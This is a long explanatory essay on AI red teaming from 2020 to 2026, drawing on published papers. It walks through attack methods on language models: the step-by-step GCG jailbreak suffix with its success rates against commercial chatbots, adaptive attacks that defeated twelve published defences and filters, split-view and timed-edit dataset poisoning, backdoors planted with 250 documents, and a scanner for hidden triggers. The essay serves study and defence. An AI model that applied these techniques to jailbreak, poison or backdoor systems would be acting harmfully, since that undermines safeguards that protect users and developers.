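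Meta used far more people to test Llama 2, the language model it released in July 2023. According to Shrivastava, there were 350 testers, including outside experts, contract workers and an internal team of about 20 employees. They asked the model how to evade taxes, start a car without a key and set up a Ponzi scheme. Cristian Canton Ferrer, who had worked on Facebook's deepfake contest, was now leading tests of this kind. He told Shrivastava that a model that refused everything would be perfectly safe but useless.

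### The White House and the hackers

In July 2023, Microsoft and six other AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House that included internal and external testing before release. Microsoft also promised independent red teaming for all its "high-risk" AI systems before deployment. Its August post did not define "high-risk" or specify how independent the testers had to be.

In August 2023, the White House supported a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy helped the organisers design the challenge. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that 2,200 people took part. Each had 50 minutes to attempt tasks from a board of 21. Judges scored the attempts, and the prize was a graphics card.

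The AI companies were reluctant at first. Sven Cattell, whose group of AI hackers led the event, told Shrivastava that the companies feared for their reputations. They agreed after he assured them that contestants would not know which company's model they were attacking. Shrivastava counts eight companies. CyberScoop names nine, apparently because it includes Microsoft, which the other lists omit.

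The contestants held nearly 17,000 conversations with the models and found about 2,700 flaws, or roughly one for every six conversations. This figure isn't comparable to the error rate in the deepfake contest, because it covers many kinds of flaw. The organisers' examples included instructions for spying on someone and a model contradicting itself. Avijit Ghosh, an AI ethics researcher, made several models get sums wrong and write a false news report about the King of Thailand. A security team in 2020 is unlikely to have recorded a wrong sum as a successful attack.

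The event brought red teaming to a much larger public, but hackers were not satisfied with the companies' progress afterwards. Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) covered a report in which people from the same conference warned that AI systems were still far too easy to break into.

### How Microsoft's workload changed

The most direct evidence of a shift within a single team comes from Microsoft. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work of the company's AI Red Team since 2021. In 2021, the team concentrated on application security, meaning ordinary software weaknesses. After Bing Chat launched, it increasingly looked for responsible-AI harms, but it continued to test for data theft, leaked passwords and ways to run an attacker's code.

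Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate this with a chart of the percentage of operations that looked for harms and for security weaknesses in each year from 2021 to 2024. The bars have no printed values, so they show the direction of the change but not its exact size.

The early bars are also based on few operations. The team had carried out more than 80 by October 2024, and DIGIT, a technology news site, cites a Microsoft report of 67 operations in 2024 alone. If all 67 took place before the October count, little more than a dozen remain for 2021, 2022 and 2023 combined. If the 67 were spread evenly over the year, about 56 came before the end of October, leaving about 25 for the three earlier years. At roughly eight a year, a single operation would move a bar by about 12 percentage points.

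The growth in the number of operations is clearer than the change in proportions. On either assumption, the team did more operations in 2024 than in the previous three years combined. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the number of new products made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built a tool called PyRIT to automate part of the work.

About three quarters of the products included software built around a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues classed 45% as apps and features, 16% as plugins and 15% as copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. The remaining 24% were models. The team's experience with the software around a model therefore remained useful for most products, even when the model was of a new kind.

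### Did the team have to start again?

Siva Kumar's 2025 column in SC Media describes a much more abrupt change. When his team got access to GPT-4, he wrote, the "tooling, taxonomy and processes we had built did not work". The team had to reconsider what an attack was, who would carry it out and what damage it could do, and "had to start all over again".

He wrote this more than two years after the event. His team's August 2023 post for Microsoft had instead presented the new work as an expansion of the old. It recommended the 2020 threat matrix, the Counterfit attack tool and a 2021 framework for assessing security risks. It also reported that Microsoft and its partners had built Counterfit into MITRE's tools earlier in 2023, months after the supposed collapse.

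This only partly refutes Siva Kumar. Companies still used plenty of classifiers in 2023, and Counterfit could be useful for testing those even if it was no use against Bing Chat. Microsoft also wanted the post to persuade security professionals to test AI systems with the teams they already had, and telling them that everything they knew was obsolete would not have helped.

Microsoft acknowledged several differences in the post. Testers now had to look for stereotypes and the glorification of violence as well as security breaches, and they had to imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. A generative model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that fails once can succeed later. Microsoft described these substantial changes as additions to an existing practice.

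Siva Kumar described a gradual change in his earlier interviews. Newman reported in Wired in August 2023, in *Microsoft’s AI Red Team Gloriously Leaps from Hiding*, that it took Siva Kumar time to make the case for covering both security and responsible AI. He told her that a security mindset alone "may not be sufficient", but did not say that it had failed. In the 2024 feature about the team, as carried by ABES, he attributed the team's success to adapting quickly and anticipating change.

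Accounts of the team's work have changed in other ways too. Anderson had said that in the attack on the cloud service, the team copied only the model, then attacked through the real portal. In Newman's later account, the team built an offline version of the system and attacked that, to avoid harming customers. Because an organisation's accounts of its own work can change like this, they are weak evidence of what worked.

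Pearce's interview is stronger evidence, because he gave it 18 months before ChatGPT and had no reason to compare the two periods. He said testers could get personal information out of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, as well as offensive text. OpenAI had trained it on public data, but as Pearce put it, "just because it was public doesn't mean it should have been public". A company that put such a model online could expose the information to anyone with access.

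Pearce also said that companies know which privacy rules apply to a database of personal details, but that data scientists were not yet sure the same rules applied to a model that had memorised those details. He said that Counterfit, the group's main tool, "kind of helps automate" this sort of work, which means that at least one member of the group had used it on a language model and found it somewhat helpful.

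He was talking about a model, not a consumer product. His remark that many security skills transferred "one-to-one" also referred to machine learning in general. It applied to skills like finding a model file on a server, which is just as possible when the file contains a chatbot, but not to judging a chatbot's reply to a distressed person.

The claim about the taxonomy is hard to accept as written, because in the same year as the column, Bullwinkel and colleagues still described their attacks, where possible, using the categories of ATT&CK and ATLAS, the successor to the 2020 threat matrix. ATLAS had needed new entries, including one for prompt injection and one for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what it should refuse). The team used these categories within a wider scheme of its own, in which the person who causes a failure may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad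 intentions.

The team also still used its older attack methods. To test Phi-4, a language model described in Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the red team spent two weeks imitating both average and hostile users. It also used a gradient-based method to compute strings of text that would defeat the safety training of an earlier model, phi-3-medium, then tried those strings on Phi-4. This is the same approach as preparing an altered image on an available model and sending it to the real product. The strings did not transfer to Phi-4, but the test shows that the team still considered the method worth trying two years after GPT-4.

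Ordinary security weaknesses also remained important. The team's 2024 BlueHat India talk, *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, gave traditional security failures "top billing" over prompt injection, despite the attention prompt injection received. One example was a set of login details left in the source code of a Copilot product, which a security red team in 2015 would have known how to exploit.

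Siva Kumar's claim is most convincing for harmful content. The 2020 matrix listed the behaviour of intruders, and it had no obvious place for a user who asks for comfort and gets dangerous medical advice. The old tests also offered no way to decide whether such advice was harmful. For this work, the team had little to build on and needed people with other training. For security work, according to the documents, the team extended what it already had.

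### Google's six attacks

Google published its own list of attacks in July 2023, a few weeks before Microsoft's post. Fabian and Crisp selected six that they considered most relevant and realistic for an AI red team. Five closely resemble attacks that Siva Kumar and colleagues had asked 28 organisations about in their 2020 interviews.

| Google's attack type, 2023 | One of Google's examples | Counterpart in the 2020 interviews |
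|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | A phisher hides white text in an email that tells a language model to label it legitimate | None |
| Training-data extraction | Someone types half a sentence about a man's absence from work, and an email tool completes it from his private messages | Model inversion, membership inference |
| Backdooring the model | A student retrains an essay grader to reward any essay with the word "Serendipity" | Backdoor |
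| Adversarial examples | A user adds noise to a photo of himself so that a website takes him for a celebrity | Adversarial examples |
| Data poisoning | An attacker puts "Serendipity" into all the top-graded essays in the training data | Poisoning |
| Exfiltration | A rival passes its customers' questions to a paid model and trains a copy on the answers | Model stealing |

The counterparts are only approximate. For training-data extraction, for example, Google was mainly concerned with text that a language model had memorised word for word. Fabian and Crisp cite research in which attackers recovered people's names, addresses and phone numbers from a language model, even though these details had appeared only once in the training data.

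In their examples, attacks in the new category still aimed to get the wrong label from a model, as the old attacks on spam filters did. The phishing filter is a language model doing a classifier's job, labeling each email as phishing or legitimate. In the other example, a model marks students' sentences as correct or incorrect, and a student adds an instruction to answer "correct". The method is new because the attacker tells the model what to do instead of working out which words lower a score.

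Fabian and Crisp expected most real attacks on AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats. To guard against poisoning and backdoors, they recommended ordinary protections, such as restricting access to a model. They warned that prompt attacks and harmful content might need several layers of defence.

In Las Vegas in August 2023, Anderson and Siva Kumar, who had helped build up Microsoft's AI security work, were also concerned about older attacks. Fortune (2023) reported on their new book and their survey of more than 80 organisations. The vast majority had no plan for responding to poisoned data or a stolen dataset, and most of the industry "would not even know it happened". Poisoning had also been the leading worry in the 2020 interviews.

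Google also tested for harmful content, although it has no heading of its own among the company's six attacks. Fabian told Shrivastava that his team tested Bard, Google's chatbot, for offensive content before the company added features such as new languages. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told Venables (2023) in an interview in *The Prompt* that Google had had a machine-learning fairness team since 2014, and that the AI red team had worked with the company's Trust and Safety staff to prevent content abuse.

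## Did the techniques for evading classifiers work on chat models?

Gradient methods, which reliably fool image classifiers, also worked on chat models, but more slowly and less dependably. People who wrote prompts by hand often did better, and Microsoft's red team found that simple methods often worked at least as well. Researchers still disagree about how much weight testers should give to gradient attacks.

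### Evasion and jailbreaking compared

An attacker who evades a classifier and one who jailbreaks a chat model both leave the model itself alone and look for an input that makes it fail. Most other things differ. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the newer problems are harder to define, to solve and to evaluate. The main differences are these:

| | Evading an image classifier | Jailbreaking a chat model |
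|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label | Content the model should refuse to produce |
| Input | Pixels, which can change by tiny amounts | Words or parts of words, which an attacker must swap whole |
| Limit on changes | Usually a small maximum for each pixel | Usually none |
| Access | The model's internals for a gradient, or its answers for trial and error | The same, but a handwritten attempt needs only the chat window |
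| Test of success | Compare the label with the correct one | Judge whether the answer is harmful |

Researchers who attack image classifiers allow only small changes to the image, such as 8 steps of brightness per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog should change the classifier's answer. A chat model that explains how to make a bomb has failed however the user worded the question, so there is no obvious reason to limit the wording. But some attacks are still too trivial to count, such as pasting in a harmful passage and asking the model to repeat it, which produces harmful output without revealing a new weakness.

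Attackers of chat products had more trouble getting access than the Azure team, which had found what it needed on an internal network. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that most commercial AI systems do not give outsiders the full access that gradient methods typically need. An outsider who sees only the chatbot's text also lacks the kind of score that revealed how to evade the toy spam filter.

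### How a gradient changes an image

An attacker can use a gradient to find which way to shift each pixel, and many tiny shifts add up. Suppose a photograph has 10,000 pixels and the classifier scores "dog" 5 points above "cat". Changing one pixel by one step of brightness changes this lead by 0.0001 points. If the attacker moves every pixel 8 steps in the direction that reduces the lead, it falls by 10,000 × 8 × 0.0001 = 8 points, and the label changes to "cat". No single pixel has changed enough for a person to notice. Real classifiers respond less evenly, so the attacker moves in small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

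Programs that search for ways to evade classifiers need little computing power and do better than people. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says this was unusual in computer security, where people have mostly devised the best attacks. When researchers turned to language models, they expected the same approach to work.

### Why words are harder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly lighter, but can only swap a token for a different one. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker with access to the internals can compute a gradient for those numbers. But following the gradient usually leads to a point between tokens. The attacker then has to use a real token nearby, and even a small change in wording can alter the model's behaviour in ways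 that the gradient did not indicate.

Trying every possibility is not practical either. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the attacker wants to add 20 of them to a request, there are about 10^90 combinations.

The attacker also needs a score to raise or lower. A classifier gives a score for each of its few labels, but a chat model can word a harmful answer in countless ways. An attacker who aims for one exact wording might miss many others that the model would produce more readily.

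### Computed suffixes

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a way around these problems. The method left the harmful request unchanged and added a suffix, a string of tokens that a program had computed. Such strings usually look like gibberish.

They did not try to make the model produce a particular harmful answer. Their program looked for a suffix that would make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, since a model that has started this way tends to carry on. It tried to minimise a quantity called the loss:

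L = −log p(target | request + suffix)

Here the target is the agreeable opening, and p is the probability that the model will produce it given the request and the suffix. The loss is about 4.6 when p is 1% and about 0.7 when p is 50%. The opening also had to restate the request. If it had only been a word of agreement, the program could have found a suffix that changed the subject, and the model would have agreed to do something harmless.

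The method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), works as follows in the version that Zou and colleagues tested:

1. Put 20 filler tokens after the request.
2. Use the gradient to estimate which 256 replacements at each position would lower the loss most.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random, run the model with each one and measure the actual loss.
4. Keep the best swap and go back to step 2, for 500 rounds.

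With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to swap one token in a 20-token suffix. The gradient narrows these to 5,120, and the program tests a tenth of them. The gradient is less useful here than it is for an image, because the attacker still has to run the model to find out which swaps help.

GCG runs the model 256,000 times to produce one suffix, while the winners of the 2021 phishing contest needed 320 queries. However, the contestants were querying somebody else's detectors, whereas GCG runs on a model that the attacker controls and can query unobserved.

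Zou and colleagues first attacked two small models whose internals were public, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one test, the attack had to make the model produce an exact harmful string, which a computer could check. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2. A very similar older method, which considered only one position in each round, succeeded on 25% and 3%.

They also computed a single suffix for 25 harmful requests together, adding each request only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They then tried it on 100 other requests, and it worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. They counted a reply as a success if it made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, which a person sometimes had to judge.

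The greater surprise was that suffixes computed on open models also worked on commercial ones. Zou and colleagues tried 388 requests on five of these, with the following success rates:

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
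| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as successful if at least one suffix worked, so the attacker had several chances. PaLM 2, a Google model, was at a further disadvantage because the researchers checked eight of its replies to each prompt. These results are for 2023 models, which their makers have since replaced.

The Azure Red Team had used the same plan when it altered an image using a public model and then sent it to the real product. Zou and colleagues suspected that their attack worked better on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. If so, Vicuna served as a rough copy of the target, like the imitation spam filter, although Vicuna was not built for that purpose.

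However, transfer between models was unpredictable. Joining three suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification. A longer search could also make a suffix less effective on other models by fitting it too closely to the models used in the search. Microsoft's red team had no success using strings computed on phi-3-medium against Phi-4.

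In another test by Zou and colleagues, one of the researchers took requests that had still failed on GPT-3.5 and reworded them by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then worked. The suffix probably helped, but the automated search had failed on these requests until a person reworded them.

### The practitioners' case against gradients

People who defended commercial systems already doubted the value of gradient attacks before chat products arrived. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* grew out of a July 2022 research seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany. Several industry participants said there that "real attackers guess", according to conference slides by Apruzzese and colleagues. The researchers then searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case involving adversarial examples or gradients.

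They next examined the phishing detector whose uncertain cases showed criminals blurring and cropping logos. None of the 100 pages they examined required a gradient to explain it. They also argued on economic grounds that an attacker takes the cheapest route to his goal, so a company should first defend against the attacks that cost least.

The evidence for this was suggestive but limited. The researchers picked their pages from those the detector had classified with low confidence, so a page optimised well enough to be confidently classified as legitimate would never have reached the analysts. An incident database has a similar gap, because victims cannot report attacks they have not noticed. Near the end of their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues asked again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

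Bullwinkel and colleagues applied the argument to generative models in 2025. The second of Microsoft's eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". They adapted the 2022 paper's title into a saying that real attackers "prompt engineer" instead, meaning they work on how their requests are worded. The 100 phishing pages were evidence about a classifier, though, and not direct evidence about chat models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say the pages evaded the detector, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues had called them uncertain cases that went to human analysts.

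Microsoft's own operations are better evidence for the lesson. In one, the red team tested a vision language model, which takes a picture and a text prompt and answers in text. The model usually refused when testers typed a request for help with something illegal, but often complied when they overlaid the same kind of instruction on the picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues attributed this to insufficient safety training, but did not say how many attempts the team made or how many worked.

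The team's earlier attack on the edge product had also used a picture, which a program had changed in ways too faint to see. In the new case, anyone could read the words. The testers did not need to hide anything, because they were playing a user who wanted the illegal content, and the picture did not have to look normal to anyone else.

Bullwinkel and colleagues had three other reasons to prefer simple methods. Calculating gradients takes a lot of computing power, it usually requires full access to the model, and the model is only one part of a product. In one operation, testers used handwritten prompts to discover a system's internal functions, get it to write a script that ran them, and extract private user data. A suffix that only stopped the model from refusing would not have done this.

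The red team also observed that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely than computed suffixes, despite the attention researchers have given to GCG. It still used gradients when it tested Phi-4 in 2024, but it recommended that testers prioritize simple methods and attacks on whole systems because real adversaries were more likely to try those.

Specialists in other kinds of detection still take a similar view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that watches a network for intruders, describes gradient attacks as a powerful research tool with little practical use in this field, since outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it. This is not independent confirmation, because the paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there are no real cases, and its own proposal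 is more attractive if resource-intensive defences are unnecessary.

### Why testers might still need strong attacks

Forums mainly show the attacks that people are willing to share. Handwritten jailbreaks spread easily because anyone can read one, understand the trick and adapt it. A computed suffix is harder to adapt, and a criminal or government that has paid to compute one has good reason to keep it private, because the company could block it once it became public. The absence of computed suffixes from forums is therefore weak evidence about what the most capable attackers use.

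Tests don't have to imitate past attacks either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists protection against a real adversary as one of three common reasons to study defences. Another reason is scientific. A model that outperforms people on ordinary pictures, but does no better than chance on slightly altered ones, must be making its decisions differently from people.

Strong attacks also help test whether a defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker, so ordinary gradient attacks fail even though the model is still easy to fool. After adapting their attacks, the researchers got past seven of the nine.

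Nasr and colleagues repeated this exercise for language models in October 2025. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nasr and Carlini had also worked on the suffix paper, so they had no obvious reason to play down gradients. They attacked 12 published defences, most of whose developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Researchers had usually tested a defence with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a standard method such as GCG, without adjusting it to the defence.

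The researchers instead let the attacker adapt. Each attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed some inputs, scored the results, selected the best and used them to make new proposals. They tried four versions:

- A gradient attack, which was GCG again.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model wrote attacks and further training rewarded it for those that scored well.
- A search in which one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10.
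- A contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The grades in the search told the program whether it was getting closer, as a classifier's score had done in older attacks.

For most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. These are some of the results:

| Defence | How it works | Highest success rate reported for an automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after any untrusted text | Above 95% |
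| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found with the help of gradients | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist instructions in untrusted text | 96% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a different task and compares its actions | 95% |

MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of a standard set of attacks, so a company relying on that test would have been badly misled. The figure for MELON is for an attacker who knows how the defence works. Without that knowledge, the search succeeded 76% of the time.

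The researchers used GCG, a gradient attack, against only one defence, RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as reinforcement learning. They still called gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly with text. So the study supports testing defences with optimised attacks, but gives little support for using gradient attacks in particular.

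It also compared an automated search with human contestants. On a selected set of tasks, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants as a group succeeded in all of them, with a task counted as a success if any contestant solved it. Several hundred people competing for money had many more ideas to draw on than any single tester would. But testers can rerun the search on the next version of a product without holding another contest.

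The result may not apply equally to jailbreaks. Ten of the 12 defences were tested against prompt injection, where someone else's text takes control of a user's assistant, and all the human contestants worked on prompt injection too. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested with requests for harmful content.

### Classifiers as filters

Four of the 12 defences were classifiers. Companies place such filters before or after a chat model to label each message or answer as safe or unsafe and block those labelled unsafe. A tester trying to get past one faces the same kind of evasion problem as with earlier classifiers, with two labels and a definite wrong answer. It is harder here because the text that gets past the filter must still have the desired effect on the chat model.

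This did not protect the filters for long. The search by Nasr and colleagues had access to each filter's confidence score, much as Pearce and Landers could read Proofpoint's. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office instructions, such as a note about a new company policy. A filter could catch these only by blocking many harmless messages as well.

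Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still thought filters were worth having, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues had made the same case for defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since that describes most real attackers.

Researchers have also used the suffix method against the kind of system that the early red teams attacked. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes using GCG against Magika, a classifier in Gmail's malware-scanning system. Magika identifies a file's type so that the system can send it to the right specialised detector, but does not judge whether the file is malicious. Testing more changes in each round strengthened the attack only up to a point, because the gradient had already picked out the most important ones.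 The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might not use gradients. Such an attacker could follow almost the same procedure by choosing changes at random and keeping those that helped.

### Deciding whether a jailbreak worked

Researchers who automated jailbreaks had no correct label to check their results against. At first they searched replies for certain phrases, and later they used another language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful, and that attackers can fool the judges. They also note that if a company builds its output filter much like the judge, the filter will appear almost perfect because both miss the same things.

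Nasr and colleagues ran into the problem in one of their own experiments, where the attacking model could choose both the phrase the target was meant to say and the text around it. The attacking model learned to repeat the phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it. These attacks scored highly but revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand.

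People are not always reliable judges either. Rando and colleagues point out that someone without the right training may not be able to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Results are also harder to compare over time with chat models, because companies update their commercial models without announcing it. If an attack works in January and fails in March, the model may have changed in between. A classifier saved on a team's own computers would stay the same until someone retrained it.

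Rando and colleagues consider some objections to their pessimistic view. One is that evading classifiers only looked like a tidier problem because researchers had simplified it. Criminals were never limited to changing a pixel by 8 steps of brightness, so jailbreaks with no limit on wording may be closer to real security. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because a chat model can refuse to explain bomb-making in every context, whereas a classifier must still label a real cat as a cat. They reply that a user can split a forbidden request into several innocent questions, which makes it hard to be sure that the model will never reveal the information.

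Rando and colleagues accept that the average attack may be less likely to succeed against newer models, but say that the worst case has barely improved. They kept this position in the version of their paper for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) also warn that research on language models could repeat the history of image classifiers, in which defences seemed to work until somebody tested them properly.

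A company red team doesn't need a formal definition of harm to find a clearly dangerous answer, and one such answer is enough to show the product's developers that something needs fixing. But if the company wants to claim that its new model is safer than the last one, it has to count failures in both, and the result will depend on what the judge considers harmful.

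## What became of poisoning, model theft and training-data extraction?

Red teams kept testing evasion after 2022, mostly as jailbreaking. It is harder to tell what happened to poisoning, model theft and training-data extraction, which Google also put on its 2023 list. Researchers have shown that all three work against language models. There is much less evidence that company red teams carried them out against generative models, and much of it consists of lists.

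### Poisoned training data

Mislabelled messages poison a spam filter by changing how strongly it associates a word with spam. Suppose the word "prize" appears in 100 of the filter's training messages, and 90 of these are labelled spam, so the filter treats the word as a strong sign of spam. If an attacker adds 400 messages that contain "prize" and are labelled "legitimate", only 90 of 500, or 18%, are labelled spam, and the filter no longer treats the word as suspicious.

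The filter's owner may notice this, because obvious spam starts to get through. A backdoor is harder to notice, since the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. In Fabian and Crisp's example of the essay grader that rewards the word "Serendipity", the developers protected the model against prompt injection but forgot to restrict access to it, so the student could train it a little further. A teacher who checked the grader on ordinary essays would find nothing wrong.

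The grader is a language model used as a classifier, and a wrong grade is easy to recognise. Fabian and Crisp also describe a poisoned model that gives favourable answers about a certain politician whenever he is mentioned. No single favourable answer is clearly an error. A tester would have to suspect a pattern first, then compare many answers about many politicians to find it.

The training data also comes from a different place. To poison a typical classifier, an attacker has to get into a company's systems or its supply of labelled examples. The makers of large language models collect text from the public internet, where an attacker can publish anything and wait for them to pick it up.

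### Code hidden in a model file

Security staff also use the word "backdoor" for malicious code hidden in a model file, which an attacker can add without touching the model's training. Many file formats store a model as a series of operations for the computer to carry out, and an attacker can add others. In Fabian and Crisp's example, someone uploads a model that supposedly rates the photographs on a user's hard drive by how attractive they are. When a user loads it, the hidden code installs malware on the machine, though the model might still rate photographs well. Even a format with no room for code can be dangerous, because the software that reads it may have memory errors that an attacker can exploit.

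This attack works the same way whether the file contains a classifier or a chatbot. Fabian and Crisp conclude that a model is effectively code and needs the protections companies already give their software supply chain, meaning the outside components that go into a product.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction between tampering with a model's code and tampering with its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Microsoft treats malicious code as a well-understood problem for ordinary security practice and malware scanners, and it scans prominent models in Foundry, its platform for AI models. In 2023, its red team had already mentioned working on a security scanner with Hugging Face, a company that runs a model-sharing website. It made sense to leave the routine part of this work to scanners, because they can check every file that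 arrives and a red team can check only a few.

### Buying a piece of the training set

Many researchers had studied what an attacker could do with poisoned data, but they usually assumed that he could get it into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether he could. Two of its authors, Will Pearce and Hyrum Anderson, had worked on Microsoft's machine-learning security. By then Pearce was at Nvidia and Anderson was at the security company Robust Intelligence. Most of the others worked at Google or Google DeepMind.

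Researchers looked at ten datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of containing the images. Anyone training a model on such a list has to download the images. By then, some of the web domains have expired because their owners stopped paying for them. An attacker can buy an expired domain and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers called this split-view poisoning because the person who compiled the list and the person who later uses it see different images.

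"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images from a list of roughly 400 million captioned images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets studied. Older lists were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

Earlier experiments had found that 0.01% was often enough for an attack, but in some of them the attacker could also change the captions. Someone who buys a domain controls only the picture, because the caption is already fixed in the list, so the comparison is less alarming than it first appears.

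The researchers described another attack, on datasets made from regular copies of a website such as Wikipedia. Editors there usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would probably not reach the copy. But the copying program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out to the minute when it would reach a given page and make the edit just before then. The editors would correct the live page, but the false text would stay in the copy used for training.

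Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind on such a dataset. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so users can discard pictures that no longer match. This also discards some harmless data, such as pictures that a site's owner has merely resized. Six of the ten datasets adopted the hashes.

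Google's red team took up this research within months. Fabian and Crisp cite the 0.01% figure, and the attacker in their story about the politician buys expired domains that used to host articles about him. They don't mention Google's staff trying this in an exercise. The people who could fix the problem were the maintainers of public datasets, most of whom had no connection to a company red team.

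### How many documents are enough?

Even 0.01% of a large language model's training data can be an enormous amount of text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the percentage hardly mattered. The work was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, with researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich.

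The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is low for text that a model predicts well and high for nonsense.

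The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training data, a figure from earlier research, the attacker would have had to place about 155,000 such documents.

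The same was true when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to comply with harmful requests if a trigger followed them. Mixing the poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones instead of 1,000 made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

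Almost anyone could publish 250 web pages, but a real attacker would have to get them past any filters the developer uses, whereas Souly and colleagues guaranteed that their documents would reach the training set. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated ones might need more examples. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training would survive the safety training a model gets before release, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

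Few red teams could repeat such a study in an ordinary project. The study took dozens of training runs, and a team that tests a finished product can't retrain the model on different data. It can, however, look for signs that someone has already poisoned the model.

### Microsoft's search for hidden triggers

One method defenders had for finding backdoors in classifiers is to search, label by label, for a small pattern that pushes every input towards that label. If such a pattern exists for one label, it is probably a trigger. This search is practical for a classifier with ten labels, but a language model has no short list of labels to go through, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 possible triggers of five tokens.

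Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get round this by making the model give the trigger away. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that someone used to poison them. The researchers found that they could often recover such examples by giving a model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, with no question after it. The model then continues with text from its training. Their scanner has four steps:

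1. Give the model this marker and collect its output under 510 different settings, which vary such things as how much randomness the program allows.
2. Look for strings that recur in the output, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Add each candidate string to some ordinary prompts, and score how much it disturbs the model.
4. Check whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers enough to count as a trigger.

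The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over the prompts:

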